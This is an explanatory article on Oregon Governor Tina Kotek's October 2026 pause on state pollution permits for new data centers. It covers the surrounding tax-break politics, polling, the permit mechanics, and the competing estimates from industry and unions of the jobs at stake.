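# Reactions to Oregon's October 2026 pause on data center permits

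## Oregon's data centers and the politics before the pause

On 9 October 2026 Tina Kotek, the Democratic governor of Oregon, told the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until 1 July 2027. Kotek has no power to declare a statewide moratorium on new development, but most large data center projects need at least one DEQ permit, so the pause halts most of them. She gave the order 25 days before an election in which she was seeking a second term. By then both she and her Republican opponent had turned against an industry that Oregon had supported with tax breaks for years.

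### What data centers are and where Oregon's stand

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run programs for people somewhere else. Streaming video, phone apps, company records and AI chatbots depend on them. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, often several buildings on a campus, run by or for one big technology company such as Amazon, Google or Meta.

The computers run day and night and turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which operators must remove or the machines fail. Many operators cool them by evaporating water, which saves electricity but can strain local water supplies. Operators also need uninterrupted power, so they keep backup generators on site, and in Oregon many of these burn diesel.

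How often the generators run is in dispute. Courtney Lee, a policy manager at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, told legislators in September that the company ran them about 12 hours a year, for testing and maintenance. Jim Doherty, a rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, thinks the true number is far higher, according to *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026). Verrus, a California startup with plans for a site in Salem, the state capital, uses batteries for backup instead of diesel generators, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB, 2026).

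The biggest hub is in Morrow and Umatilla counties, along the Columbia River in northeastern Oregon. Amazon started building there 15 years ago, and the two counties now have more than 50 data centers. Morrow County has about 12,000 residents. The buildings east of the Cascade mountains tend to be large. A project manager from the research firm ECOnorthwest told legislators that they cover 15.7 million square feet, or about 270 football fields. In early September, DEQ was taking public comment on a draft permit for another Amazon project near the town of Boardman.

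Hillsboro is a suburb west of Portland in Washington County, the second most populous county in Oregon. The columnist Stapilus (2026) argues in *Will data centers be Oregon's big political issue this fall?* that the county did the most to turn the state Democratic. Many more voters live near the data centers there. The other two hubs are smaller. Google dominates The Dalles, in the Columbia River Gorge, and Meta has built in Prineville, in central Oregon (Axios, 2026).

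Sources disagree on how many data centers Oregon has. Dake (2026), in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*, put the total at about 130 in July. The Pew Research Center counted 115 in operation and 27 on the way, which Axios reported as ninth among the states. The tracking website Cleanview lists 93 operating data centers, which it says use 5,098 megawatts, and 32 planned ones. The counts probably differ partly because some sources count buildings and others count campuses. Stapilus notes that the count for Washington County alone ranges from a dozen to three dozen, depending on the method.

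*Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (Nanguneri, 2026) says companies came to Oregon because it has no sales tax, gives industry generous property tax breaks, and has relatively cheap electricity. The lack of a sales tax is worth more to a data center than to most businesses because so much of its cost is equipment that the owner has to keep replacing. Of the three, state politicians control the property tax breaks most directly, and they fought over those first.

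### The tax breaks and House Bill 4084

Oregon has two relevant property tax programs. In enterprise zones, which date from the 1980s, a company pays no property tax on a new investment for five to ten years, depending on the location. In return, the area is supposed to get investment and jobs. The Strategic Investment Program exempts part of a very large investment from property tax.

Lawmakers designed enterprise zones for industry in general, but data centers now take most of the benefit. A 2012 law contributed to this by guaranteeing that technology companies with data centers in the zones would pay tax only on their physical assets, not on the value of their brand or network in Oregon. Kotek, then a state representative, voted for it. Data centers' tax breaks now exceed $400 million a year. Because of these breaks, Doherty is unimpressed by Amazon's gifts to his county. He told Sierra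 that a company paying "10 cents on the dollar" and then giving away another 10 cents is not practicing philanthropy.

Early in 2026 Kotek proposed expanding the enterprise zone program to boost the economy, and at first resisted calls to leave data centers out of the expansion. After a backlash she backed an amended bill, House Bill 4084. The law bars new data centers from enterprise zone tax breaks from 5 June 2026 until 90 days after the Legislature ends its 2027 session. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a law firm's note to developers, puts the likely end in fall 2027 or later. Nanguneri describes the bar slightly more narrowly, as covering one of the enterprise zone programs.

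The law's effect is limited. Data centers that already had tax breaks keep them, as do projects still in planning or construction that had won approval before June. Companies had months of warning, and OPB (2026) reported in July that they rushed to qualify before the deadline, which set off a legal fight. New data centers can also still seek tax breaks through the Strategic Investment Program, which is meant for very large investments such as hyperscale projects.

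### Kotek's steps from July to September

In January 2026 Kotek set up a Data Center Advisory Committee to recommend policy, and for months she answered most questions about data centers by saying she would wait for its recommendations. Waiting then became harder. In May Janeen Sollman, a Democratic state senator from the Hillsboro area, lost her primary to Myrna Muñoz, a union-backed newcomer, after a campaign in which opponents tied Sollman to data centers. Hillsboro adopted the state's first local moratorium in late July.

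That same week, Salem residents learned that Verrus wanted to build a $5 billion data center on 32 acres of state-owned land at the edge of their city. The city had been negotiating under a non-disclosure agreement. Dozens of residents protested at a council meeting on 27 July, and on 30 July Kotek canceled the land sale. Dake noted at the time that it was unclear whether the cancellation would stop the project, or even fully undo the land deal.

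On 7 August Kotek went further and backed local moratoriums in general until the committee had reported and the Legislature could act. Her office conceded in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* that the state lacked the authority to impose one. Days earlier, four Democratic legislators had announced that in 2027 they would propose a three-year statewide moratorium on large data centers. In *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*, Baumhardt (2026) counted 15 other states with proposals for a pause in the previous year.

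The third step came on 8 September, when Kotek told a rally outside the Capitol that she now wanted the Legislature to pass a statewide moratorium. The same day she ordered the state-land pause, which requires every state agency to stop work on requests for state property for data center projects unless the agency has already approved them. The order covers sales, transfers, leases, rentals, land-use permits, and easements and rights-of-way (rights to cross or use land without owning it). It runs through 1 July 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature takes statewide action first, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," Kotek told the crowd, as quoted in KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

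The restriction on state land had little effect where most of the building was happening. Morrow County's planner, Tamra Mabbott, told Sierra she did not think any of the projects planned there involved state land. David Sykes, who chairs the county commission, said the state could do as it liked with its own property but that decisions about private land belonged to local government. The rules on easements and rights-of-way might have affected an occasional power line or pipe, but a company could otherwise keep building on private land in a county that wanted the project. The October order was much stronger because it applied to pollution permits, which some projects need even on private land.

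### What voters told pollsters

The most detailed evidence on public opinion comes from DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026). DHM, a nonpartisan polling firm near Portland, paid for the survey itself. It questioned 600 registered voters by phone or online from 23 to 28 July. The margin of error was 4 points. Most interviews took place before the Salem project became statewide news.

Of those 600 voters, 71% had a negative impression of data centers, including 49% who were "very negative", and 21% had a positive one. A smaller share, 61%, had a negative impression of artificial intelligence, though DHM asked only half the sample that question.

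The firm then read out policies and asked whether people supported or opposed them.

| Policy, in DHM's words or close to them | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction" | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| Tax breaks for AI data centers and the jobs they bring | 21% | 73% | 6% |

The first question doesn't specify the length of the halt or mention any drawbacks, and its reference to "AI" data centers may draw support from some people who mainly dislike AI. A question about a three-year moratorium that mentioned construction layoffs could well get less support. The tax question is worded more favorably to data centers, since it lists construction and technology jobs as a benefit, but 73% still said no. In the same survey, 76% rated Oregon's economy as poor, and voters that gloomy might have been expected to want the jobs.

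Support for a halt crossed party lines but was weaker among Republicans. *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026) reported support from 77% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans. The sample included only about 144 Republicans, so the margin of error on the 51% is roughly 8 points, and it is safer to say that Republicans were split or leaning in favor than that a majority wanted a halt. Opposition to tax breaks was clearer across the state, at between 72% and 75% in the Portland area, the Willamette Valley and the rest of Oregon.

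DHM also found that voters considered Democrats more likely to support a halt, by 58% to 17%, and Republicans more likely to support tax breaks, by 59% to 18%. This was an advantage for Kotek as long as no one drew attention to her own record on tax breaks.

A second DHM poll, which OPB commissioned, had similar results among likely voters. Nearly two-thirds favored a temporary ban on data centers and more than 70% opposed one near their home, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026), published on 13 October. The questions probably come from the survey whose results on the governor's race OPB had released on 30 September. If so, voters answered them before the permit pause. In a Gallup poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, seven in ten American adults also did not want an AI data center near them.

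### The governor's race

Kotek's opponent was Christine Drazan, a Republican state senator from Canby who had lost to her in 2022. Through August, neither candidate had a clear position on data centers. Drazan said communities should be free to reject data centers, but she opposed an "arbitrary moratorium" and said she would keep the existing tax breaks. Kotek called Oregon a "cheap date" for data centers, but said in a television interview that the state should have more of them over time if it could get the terms right.

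Drazan and Kotek attacked each other's records on data centers. Drazan blamed Kotek for more than a decade of tax giveaways, starting with the 2012 vote, and ran an advertisement saying she had "rolled out the red carpet" for the industry. Kotek pointed to Drazan's vote against the POWER Act, a 2025 law that required the largest electric utilities to put data centers in a separate customer class so that data centers, not households, would pay for the new power supply they require. John Horvick of DHM told Nanguneri that it was "basic blocking and tackling" to portray an opponent as a friend of data centers.

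On 8 September, both candidates for governor came out for a moratorium within hours of each other, Dake and VanderHart (2026) reported in *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor’s race*. After that, they disagreed mostly about who should have acted sooner.

The poll that OPB (2026) published on 30 September had Drazan slightly ahead in the governor's race, within the margin of error. On 8 October, the day before the permit pause, OPB's *2 new polls suggest Kotek may lead in Oregon governor’s race* (2026) described the first public polling to put Kotek in front, so the pause does not explain that lead.

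The Associated Press called the governor's race for Kotek in the early hours of 4 November (*Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon*, 2026). Early returns had her ahead of Drazan by 51.8% to 45.5% (VanderHart and Dake, *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election*, 2026), and Drazan conceded on 6 November (VanderHart, *‘I’m back to work’*, 2026). The result is hard to read as a verdict on the permit pause, because voters had no candidate who opposed a moratorium, and the Associated Press listed homelessness, mental health and education as the themes of Kotek's campaign. Her win means she will be governor when the order runs out on 1 July 2027 and will be bargaining with the Legislature over a replacement before then.

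## What the permit pause stops and how regulators apply it

Kotek gave the order in a letter to DEQ director Leah Feldon, replying to a 6 October update on the agency's air permitting process. According to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), she halted DEQ's permits for data center projects and also told the agency to stop processing applications from cities and counties that want to renew or modify their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers.

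DEQ had spent the previous year trying to issue air permits faster. Its presentation to a House committee, *Air Quality Permitting Improvement Initiatives* (2025), listed a permit template for data centers and a new team that only writes permits. The October update appears to have been a progress report on that work.

The pause covers two kinds of air pollution permit (the Air Contaminant Discharge Permit and the Title V permit) and two kinds of wastewater permit (the NPDES and WPCF permits), according to the letter as reported in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (McNamara, 2026).

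### The air permit for backup generators

In a blackout, a large data center's batteries last about 10 minutes. According to *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026), the operator then starts dozens or even hundreds of diesel generators, each the size of a train car. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine soot, which harm the heart and lungs. Hospitals also keep diesel generators, but far fewer. The generators at OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system, can supply 18 megawatts, compared with about 3,700 megawatts for those at Amazon's 14 data centers around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla.

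DEQ has permitted 39 data center campuses statewide, with 2,482 large generators, according to *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026), a presentation to the Data Center Advisory Committee. Their combined capacity has grown from 135 megawatts in 2012 to 6,328 megawatts now.

Each campus needs a Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit before it is built, because for smaller polluters this permit covers construction as well as operation. Larger polluters, such as pulp mills and power plants, need a federal Title V permit. For data centers, the threshold is 100 tons a year of any of the main regulated pollutants. A big campus could exceed that if it ran all its generators around the clock, so it accepts legal limits on running hours or fuel to stay below the threshold. Every permitted data center in Oregon has done this, and none has a Title V permit. The pause also covers Title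 V permits, but this makes little practical difference except to prevent developers from applying for one instead.

Federal rules allow each generator 100 hours a year of testing, maintenance and other non-emergency use, and most Oregon permits allow less. Loyd describes the usual routine as a 30-minute test every two weeks plus an annual test under load. The short tests add up to about 13 hours a year, which is close to Amazon's figure of 12.

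Permits do much less to control pollution during a blackout. They cap fuel at around 700,000 gallons a year for each campus, but Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, told Ehrlich that data centers would burn more than that in a long emergency and "we're not going to stop that". The amount of exhaust then depends mostly on how many generators a region has and how clean they are. The pause keeps that number from growing but does not affect generators the state has already permitted.

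The pause may also hold back cleaner equipment. Since 2025, DEQ has offered a faster permit to data centers whose generators all have three kinds of emission control, or equivalent technology. These applicants can skip modeling how exhaust would spread from their site, according to Trinity Consultants' *Oregon DEQ Tier 4 Fast-Track Air Permit Pathway for Data Centers*. DEQ had not issued any of these permits by the end of July, though Loyd reported growing interest. The published accounts of Kotek's letter do not suggest an exception for these permits.

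### Water permits and city sewers

Water leaves a cooling system warm, and it may contain chemical additives as well as whatever was in the source water. The permit a data center needs depends on where it sends this water and how much it sends. *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026) set out four options for the advisory committee.

| Where the wastewater goes | Gallons per day | Permit |
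|---|---|---|
| Onto land | Up to 25,000 | WPCF general permit |
| Onto land | More than 25,000 | WPCF individual permit |
| Into a river or other surface water | Up to 500,000 | NPDES general permit |
| Into a river or other surface water | More than 500,000 | NPDES individual permit |

WPCF stands for Water Pollution Control Facility and NPDES for National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System, the federal permit program for surface water. A general permit covers many similar facilities, while DEQ writes an individual permit for one site. It is unclear whether the pause stops a data center from signing up for an existing general permit.

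Many data centers use none of these permits because they send their wastewater to a city sewer. Kucinski names Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla as cities that accept it. The city gives the data center permission and sets conditions on volume, heat and treatment. But the city's own treatment plant needs a DEQ permit, and a large new customer may require changes to it. Kotek probably included cities and counties because a developer could otherwise have avoided the water part of the pause by connecting to a sewer.

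The instruction on renewals is harder to interpret. A city that already treats data center wastewater must renew its permit from time to time, even if no new data center is coming. OPB's wording, "to accommodate data centers", could cover that renewal or only one that allows for growth. The city's sewers would probably keep running either way, because DEQ can leave an expired permit in force if the city applied for renewal on time. DEQ already has a backlog of such permits. The city would have to keep to its old limits, which matters mainly if it has promised capacity to a new data center.

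### Where work on an application stops

A company first files a written application. DEQ staff check that it is complete and study the likely pollution. For an air permit, they assess the health risk from toxic emissions and whether the surrounding air would still meet federal standards. For wastewater that goes onto land, they check that it won't contaminate groundwater. They then write a draft permit with limits and reporting rules. DEQ publishes the draft for public comment and may hold a hearing. It issues or refuses the permit only after considering the comments.

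DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow said that during the pause, staff keep working on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage and then stop, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). Amazon's application for its new Boardman site had already reached that stage in September.

As a result, the pause delays some applications much more than others. Suppose that DEQ needs six months to draft a permit and another three to take comments and decide (these are round numbers for illustration, not DEQ's actual averages). One company files its application on 9 October 2026, the day of Kotek's letter. Another company's draft permit is ready for public comment that day.

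| | Newly filed | Ready for public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision if there were no pause | 9 July 2027 | 9 January 2027 |
| Draft finished | 9 April 2027 | 9 October 2026 |
| Time the finished draft waits | About 12 weeks | About 38 weeks |
| Decision with the pause | About 1 October 2027 | About 1 October 2027 |

The company with the finished draft loses almost nine months, along with its entire six-month lead. The company that has just filed loses less than three months, because DEQ spends most of the pause doing work it would have to do anyway. If that company's draft took nine months or longer to write, the company would lose no time. If DEQ had stopped all work, both companies would have lost 38 weeks.

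Actual delays could be longer because several finished drafts may come up for comment together in July 2027, and DEQ was behind on its air permits before the pause. DEQ told legislators that 71% of its Air Contaminant Discharge Permits were up to date in September 2025, against a target of 80%. If the Legislature changes the rules in the meantime, DEQ would also have to revise drafts it wrote under the old ones.

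### What the pause leaves alone

Permits that DEQ has already issued remain valid, so existing data centers can keep running and a company that has its permits can keep building. That may allow a fair amount of construction, since DEQ has permitted 6,328 megawatts of generators and companies may not have installed all of them. Permits issued to cities also remain valid. DEQ finished a new wastewater permit for The Dalles, where Google has its data centers, on 1 August 2025, according to Oregon DEQ's *2025 NPDES Individual Permit Issuance Plan* (2025). The pause doesn't cancel that permit, but it would block changing it to accommodate another data center.

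Some projects need no new permit from DEQ. An operator can replace servers in an existing building, as long as it doesn't need more generators or a different wastewater permit. A new data center might also avoid the pause if it used batteries instead of diesel, as Verrus planned to do in Salem, and connected to a sewer whose permit already had room for it. Few large projects are likely to meet both conditions.

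Kotek's instructions went only to DEQ. Cities and counties can still approve land use and negotiate tax deals, and utilities can still plan power lines. A developer could use the nine-month pause to get everything else ready.

Oregon's order has no reported minimum project size. New York's pause, which its governor also imposed by order, applies only to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). New York's pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, while Oregon's has a fixed end date. In Oregon, the need for a permit partly serves as a size limit, because the largest projects are the least likely to be able to proceed without a permit.

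### Kotek's reasons and how the order became public

Kotek wrote that the pause would let her "evaluate and digest recommendations forthcoming from the Advisory Committee" and would "provide space for policy and/or regulatory reforms" in the 2027 legislative session. In the published excerpts, she does not argue that the projects waiting for permits would break any pollution rule. Local governments have since asked a court to decide whether she had the authority to order the pause.

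The committee's report was originally due by October 2026, according to the Oregon Governor's Office in *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*. By September it was clear that the final version would be late, because the public had until 24 October to comment on a preliminary one. The delay made a pause more urgent, since without one DEQ could have spent the months before the session approving projects under rules that the governor expected to change.

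Kotek announced the state-land pause at a rally but did not announce the permit pause. She sent the letter on a Friday. The following Tuesday, 13 October, Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for a three-year statewide moratorium, shared the news by email. OPB then obtained the letter and DEQ's update from Kotek's office. Kotek and Drazan held their last debate that Tuesday evening. In the days before the debate, Kotek had used her official channels to promote her support for immigrants and an order on health care costs, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026).

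Her silence is a little surprising, since two-thirds of voters had told DHM they wanted a halt and this was the stronger of her two orders. Her office told reporters that no state agency was considering a data center on state property, so the state-land pause had no such project to stop.

### What could replace the pause

The pause ends on 1 July 2027 unless Kotek withdraws or extends it, or a court or the Legislature steps in. Kotek wants the Legislature to have new rules in place by then, and the Data Center Advisory Committee has given her a list of proposals.

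Its seven members include two energy policy specialists, who serve as co-chairs, and Dan Dorran, who chairs the commission in Umatilla County, one of the governments now challenging the pause in court. They met seven times between February and August. Kotek had asked for an analysis of the costs and benefits of data centers by mid-September, but later asked the members to synthesize their work instead. The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026) describes the resulting 20-page paper as having "more considerations than conclusions".

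The final report, released on 2 December, is much more specific and recommends cutting property tax breaks for future data centers in half. Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) notes that a related proposal to deny operators tax breaks on replacement computers could cost companies even more, because servers go out of date within a few years. The committee also wants a standard payment to schools, equal to 30% of the property tax a company would owe without incentives.

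Several other proposals would change what DEQ has to check or what companies have to build:

- Data centers would phase out diesel backup generators.
- New data centers would use clean energy from the start, and existing ones would switch over four years.
- Operators would report their water use and wastewater every month.
- Developers could not build on high-value farmland, and projects within 1,500 feet of homes or schools would get extra review.
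- Permit applications would have to name the ultimate parent company, and public bodies could not sign non-disclosure agreements that hide a project's use of public resources.

The diesel proposal matters most for applications now waiting at DEQ. Data centers need an air permit because of their backup generators, so a phase-out could force developers to redesign projects whose drafts are already finished. The disruption would depend on whether lawmakers applied the rule to pending applications and how long they gave companies to comply.

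According to McNamara (2026), in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*, the report is advice to the governor. Kotek decides which parts to pursue, and none of it is law. Neither McNamara nor Focal News lists a moratorium among the recommendations, and Newsberg (2026) reports that the advisers declined to call for one in August. Co-chair Margaret Hoffmann told Focal News that the state needed to send "a clear market signal" about the standards data centers would have to meet. This implies that Oregon would keep approving data centers, but on stricter terms.

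Four Democratic legislators plan to propose a three-year moratorium that would go much further than the pause. The sponsors, Senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin and Representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi, cite demand for energy and water, the loss of farmland, unfair taxes and the industry's secrecy. The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, several conservation groups and some farm owners support them. In March, Golden failed to get data centers excluded from all of the state's property tax incentives. He told Baumhardt in August that this was "a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago".

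Kotek has asked for a statewide moratorium too, but has not publicly committed to three years. A moratorium is compatible with the committee's recommendations, since lawmakers could stop new projects while agencies write the rules.

The session begins in January 2027, and Kotek wants reforms passed within its first 60 days, according to Focal News. That would leave more than three months before the pause ends. If lawmakers took until summer, or passed a law that took effect later in the year, DEQ could resume issuing permits under the old rules on 1 July unless Kotek extended her order.

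## Amazon, other developers and construction unions on jobs and investment

Amazon objected to the permit pause on 13 October, the day the news came out. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon Web Services' vice president of public policy for the Americas, said Kotek had acted "abruptly" and "without meaningful stakeholder engagement" with the workers, businesses and towns affected, OPB reported. According to the Corvallis Advocate, Kellogg predicted that the pause would "eliminate" thousands of construction jobs and "hundreds of onsite operational jobs", stop billions of dollars in investment, and hurt towns and small businesses that depend on the revenue.

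In the published parts of the statement, Kellogg named no projects and did not explain where the numbers came from. It is also unclear whether they cover Amazon alone or the whole industry. Amazon's study of its economic effect in the region (AWS, 2024) is based partly on IMPLAN, a widely used model that traces how a company's spending spreads to local suppliers and shops. But the study came out two years before the pause, so it can't show which future jobs the pause puts at risk.

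### Whether Kotek consulted anyone

Kellogg's complaint about consultation is fair when applied to the order itself. Kotek gave no public notice of it, and she sent the letter 15 days before public comment closed on her advisory committee's preliminary paper.

Before the pause, the state had asked for views on data centers in general. For its first meeting, on 27 February, the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026) invited leaders of the state building trades council, the laborers' union and two locals of the electricians' union to a panel on what data centers do for Oregon's workforce. Local government was also represented, because Dan Dorran of Umatilla County was a member of the committee.

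At a legislative hearing on 8 September, Amazon representatives talked about the streaming services and apps that data centers run and the billions of dollars the company had invested in rural Oregon, according to Sierra. Courtney Lee said an Amazon data center used less water than the area's farms, and that the company paid for grid improvements so that other customers' rates would not rise. Representative Mark Gamba, who chaired the hearing, asked about generative AI. Sheena Sharma, an Amazon economic development manager, replied that the company had come to eastern Oregon before the "latest generative AI craze", but would not say how many of its data centers in the state were dedicated to generative AI.

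Amazon was also spending money to improve its image. It sponsored more events in eastern Oregon and in early October pledged $1 billion, OPB reported in an article on the company's donations to political candidates and rural communities. Amazon had courted local officials for years. In July 2023, less than a month after Kelly Doherty joined the Port of Morrow commission, an Amazon representative emailed congratulations and offered an introduction to Lee and Sharma.

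### Other companies and business groups

The first reports on the pause, by OPB, The Corvallis Advocate and McNamara, quoted no developer except Amazon. Its statement may not represent the views of Google, Meta or Microsoft. Amazon has more at stake than most developers because of its pending application at Boardman.

Oregon Business & Industry, the state's main business lobby, has 1,600 member companies that employ more than 250,000 Oregonians. It had opposed an earlier and milder restriction, which would have barred new data centers from enterprise zone tax breaks. Duke Shepard, the group's policy director, set out its position in *Support for HB 4804* (Shepard, 2026) on 2 March, while legislators were considering the bar. He called it "an overreaction in a compressed time frame" and argued that local communities should make these decisions. He also complained that the amendment did not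 define a data center, and predicted lawsuits over how many servers a building must contain to count as one. The group would presumably dislike the permit pause even more, since it considered the tax bar too hasty even though legislators had debated it.

### What the construction unions have said

Construction unions defended data centers for much of 2026, but the main ones do not appear to have issued a public statement on the permit pause. They include the Oregon State Building and Construction Trades Council, the plumbers' and steamfitters' Local 290, and two locals of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), Local 48 in Portland and Local 112, which covers northeastern Oregon. The Oregon Labor Federation, the state branch of the AFL-CIO, does not seem to have responded either. Most of these groups had taken positions earlier in the year, directly or through a parent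 union.

The unions made their most detailed case in March, also against the tax bar. In *House Bill 4084C* (2026), a letter to legislators, UA Local 290, the Oregon State Association of Electrical Workers and IBEW Local 48 said data centers had created union jobs in rural areas as well as around Portland. In Deschutes County, in central Oregon, the work helped the IBEW expand its workforce and build a training center that now serves several industries. The unions also argued that the jobs continue after a building opens, because operators keep paying for maintenance, refurbishment and upgrades. They warned that members were already leaving the state to find work.

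By summer, about one in six of Local 48's around 6,000 members was out of work, according to Willamette Week's *Portland’s Union Electricians Are Moving to Idaho at an Alarming Rate* (2026). Hundreds of electricians were moving to Boise, where the chipmaker Micron was paying $65 an hour plus $200 a day for expenses. Others were leaving for data center projects in Reno, Nevada, and Kennewick, Washington. The permit pause did not cause the unemployment or the departures, which the newspaper blamed on a shortage of large projects around Portland and a slowdown at Intel, long a steady source of work.

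Electricians have more to gain from data centers than most trades do. The IBEW says 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget goes to the electrical subcontractor. In July, Chris Carpenter, Local 48's political director, told the Hillsboro City Council that members had "serious concerns" about its planned moratorium because the projects could put hundreds of them to work close to home. Willamette Week's *Big Contribution From Electrical Workers Puts Kotek in a Difficult Spot* (2026) reported that the national union has asked all its members, including those in Local 112, to lobby Congress against bans on data center construction and for strong labor standards instead.

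That contribution may help explain why the unions said so little in October. Local 48 gave Kotek's campaign $400,000 on 25 June, by far its largest gift to any candidate since the state's online records began in 2006. Carpenter said the money was meant to help a longtime friend of labor defeat a Republican. Kotek ordered the pause less than four months later, shortly before the election. Attacking her then would have helped Drazan, who also supported a moratorium. The election doesn't explain why the unions apparently stayed quiet afterward, and their silence is weak evidence that they accept the pause.

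Other parts of the labor movement never shared the electricians' enthusiasm. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a national split in the AFL-CIO between members who want the construction work and those who fear that AI will take their jobs. In Oregon, the Labor Federation took a middle position. On 18 August its board passed a resolution supporting "high-road standards" for data centers, meaning roughly good pay and conditions and a fair return to the public. Its president, Graham Trainor, said data centers would be "a significant part of Oregon's economic future".

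Kotek made the unions a similar promise in August. Asked about the IBEW, she said that when data center development came back, "the jobs will be union jobs". The value of that promise to electricians who are out of work now depends on how soon development comes back.

### How many construction jobs are at stake

The main independent estimate comes from the research firm ECOnorthwest (2026), which worked with the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center. The firm presented its results to the advisory committee in July and called all of them preliminary. According to McNamara, the committee cited the firm's estimate that data center construction in Oregon had directly created about 3,900 jobs and $980 million in labor income.

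Amazon's prediction of "thousands" of lost construction jobs is large compared with ECOnorthwest's figure for the whole state, since even 2,000 jobs would be more than half of it. The comparison is rough because ECOnorthwest's figure is quoted without a time period. Its estimate also works out to about $250,000 in labor income per job. An electrician on $65 an hour earns about $135,000 in a full year, before benefits and overtime, so each "job" may represent more than a year of work.

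A single very large campus can employ thousands of builders, though. In February, a presentation to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026) described a Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are developing in Abilene, Texas. The presentation listed 6,000 jobs during construction of the 800-acre campus, which is designed to use 1.2 gigawatts of power. Amazon recently bought nearly 1,300 acres at Boardman for a data center, according to *Data Centers* (2026), a critique of the industry by the environmental group Tualatin Riverkeepers. If Amazon meant to build there on a scale similar to Abilene's, its prediction would be believable as a count of workers at the busiest point.

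The advisory committee partly disagreed with critics who dismiss construction jobs as temporary. It found that a company usually expands a campus over several years, so builders can move from one phase to the next. By its count, data centers account for about 15% of all employment in Morrow County, a share that appears to include construction. This supports the unions' point about continuing work, but it also makes the county more vulnerable if a long pause interrupts these projects. Refurbishment work is less at risk because it usually needs no new DEQ permit.

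### How many permanent jobs data centers provide

Existing Oregon data centers can keep operating during the pause, so it should not eliminate any current jobs there. The "hundreds of onsite operational jobs" in Kellogg's statement must therefore be mostly jobs that Amazon or others expected to create.

Estimates of how many permanent jobs the industry provides vary widely. Economists separate direct jobs at the data centers from indirect jobs at suppliers and induced jobs, which are supported by the local spending of workers in both groups. ECOnorthwest put direct jobs in existing operations at 2,630 and the total at 10,400, according to McNamara, who noted that these are not estimates of jobs affected by the pause.

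*Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), which the accounting firm PwC prepared for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, put Oregon's total at 47,690 jobs in 2023, more than four times ECOnorthwest's figure. PwC included construction, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It also started from a much higher number of direct jobs, as did Axios' *Data center employment booming in Oregon* (2025), which used Census Bureau data. The federal industry category that contains data centers also includes data processing and web hosting businesses, where many people work in ordinary offices.

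Tualatin Riverkeepers reported that 11 major operators with property tax breaks in Washington County had only 284 jobs between them in the 2025–26 tax year. The group opposes the tax breaks, and its count probably leaves out some contractors and employees of companies that rent space in the buildings.

| Source | Direct jobs | Total with indirect and induced jobs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
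| Tualatin Riverkeepers | 284 | Not given | 11 operators with tax breaks in Washington County, 2025–26 |
| ECOnorthwest | 2,630 | 10,400 | Existing data center operations in Oregon, modeled |
| Axios | More than 8,000 | Not given | Oregon data center industry in Census Bureau data, 2024 |
| PwC | 9,310 | 47,690 | Oregon data center industry in 2023, with construction in the total |

ECOnorthwest's count of direct jobs is the most useful figure for judging what a new data center would bring. Estimates of the number of data centers in Oregon range from 93 to 130, which works out to an average of 20 to 28 direct jobs at each. Larger buildings have more staff, but not in proportion to their size. The Abilene campus was expected to have 300 permanent jobs, or one for every 20 construction jobs.

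Kellogg's figure of "hundreds" of permanent jobs is plausible if it covers several finished campuses, but probably too high if it covers only what would have opened by July 2027. Oregon's data centers use about 5,100 megawatts, by Cleanview's count, and have about one direct job for every two megawatts. Abilene would have one for every four. At those rates, developers would need to build roughly 400 to 800 megawatts of new data centers to create even 200 permanent jobs. That is a lot, 8% to 16% of what the state has now, but a few hyperscale projects could reach it.

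Tualatin Riverkeepers also calculated that the jobs cost the public nearly $300,000 each for one year, dividing the $85 million in property tax that Hillsboro data centers avoid for 2026 by 284 jobs. The group acknowledges that this leaves out construction and supplier jobs. The calculation also divides one city's tax losses by a whole county's jobs, and it assumes that the companies would have built in Hillsboro without the tax breaks. If some would have gone elsewhere, the true cost per job is lower.

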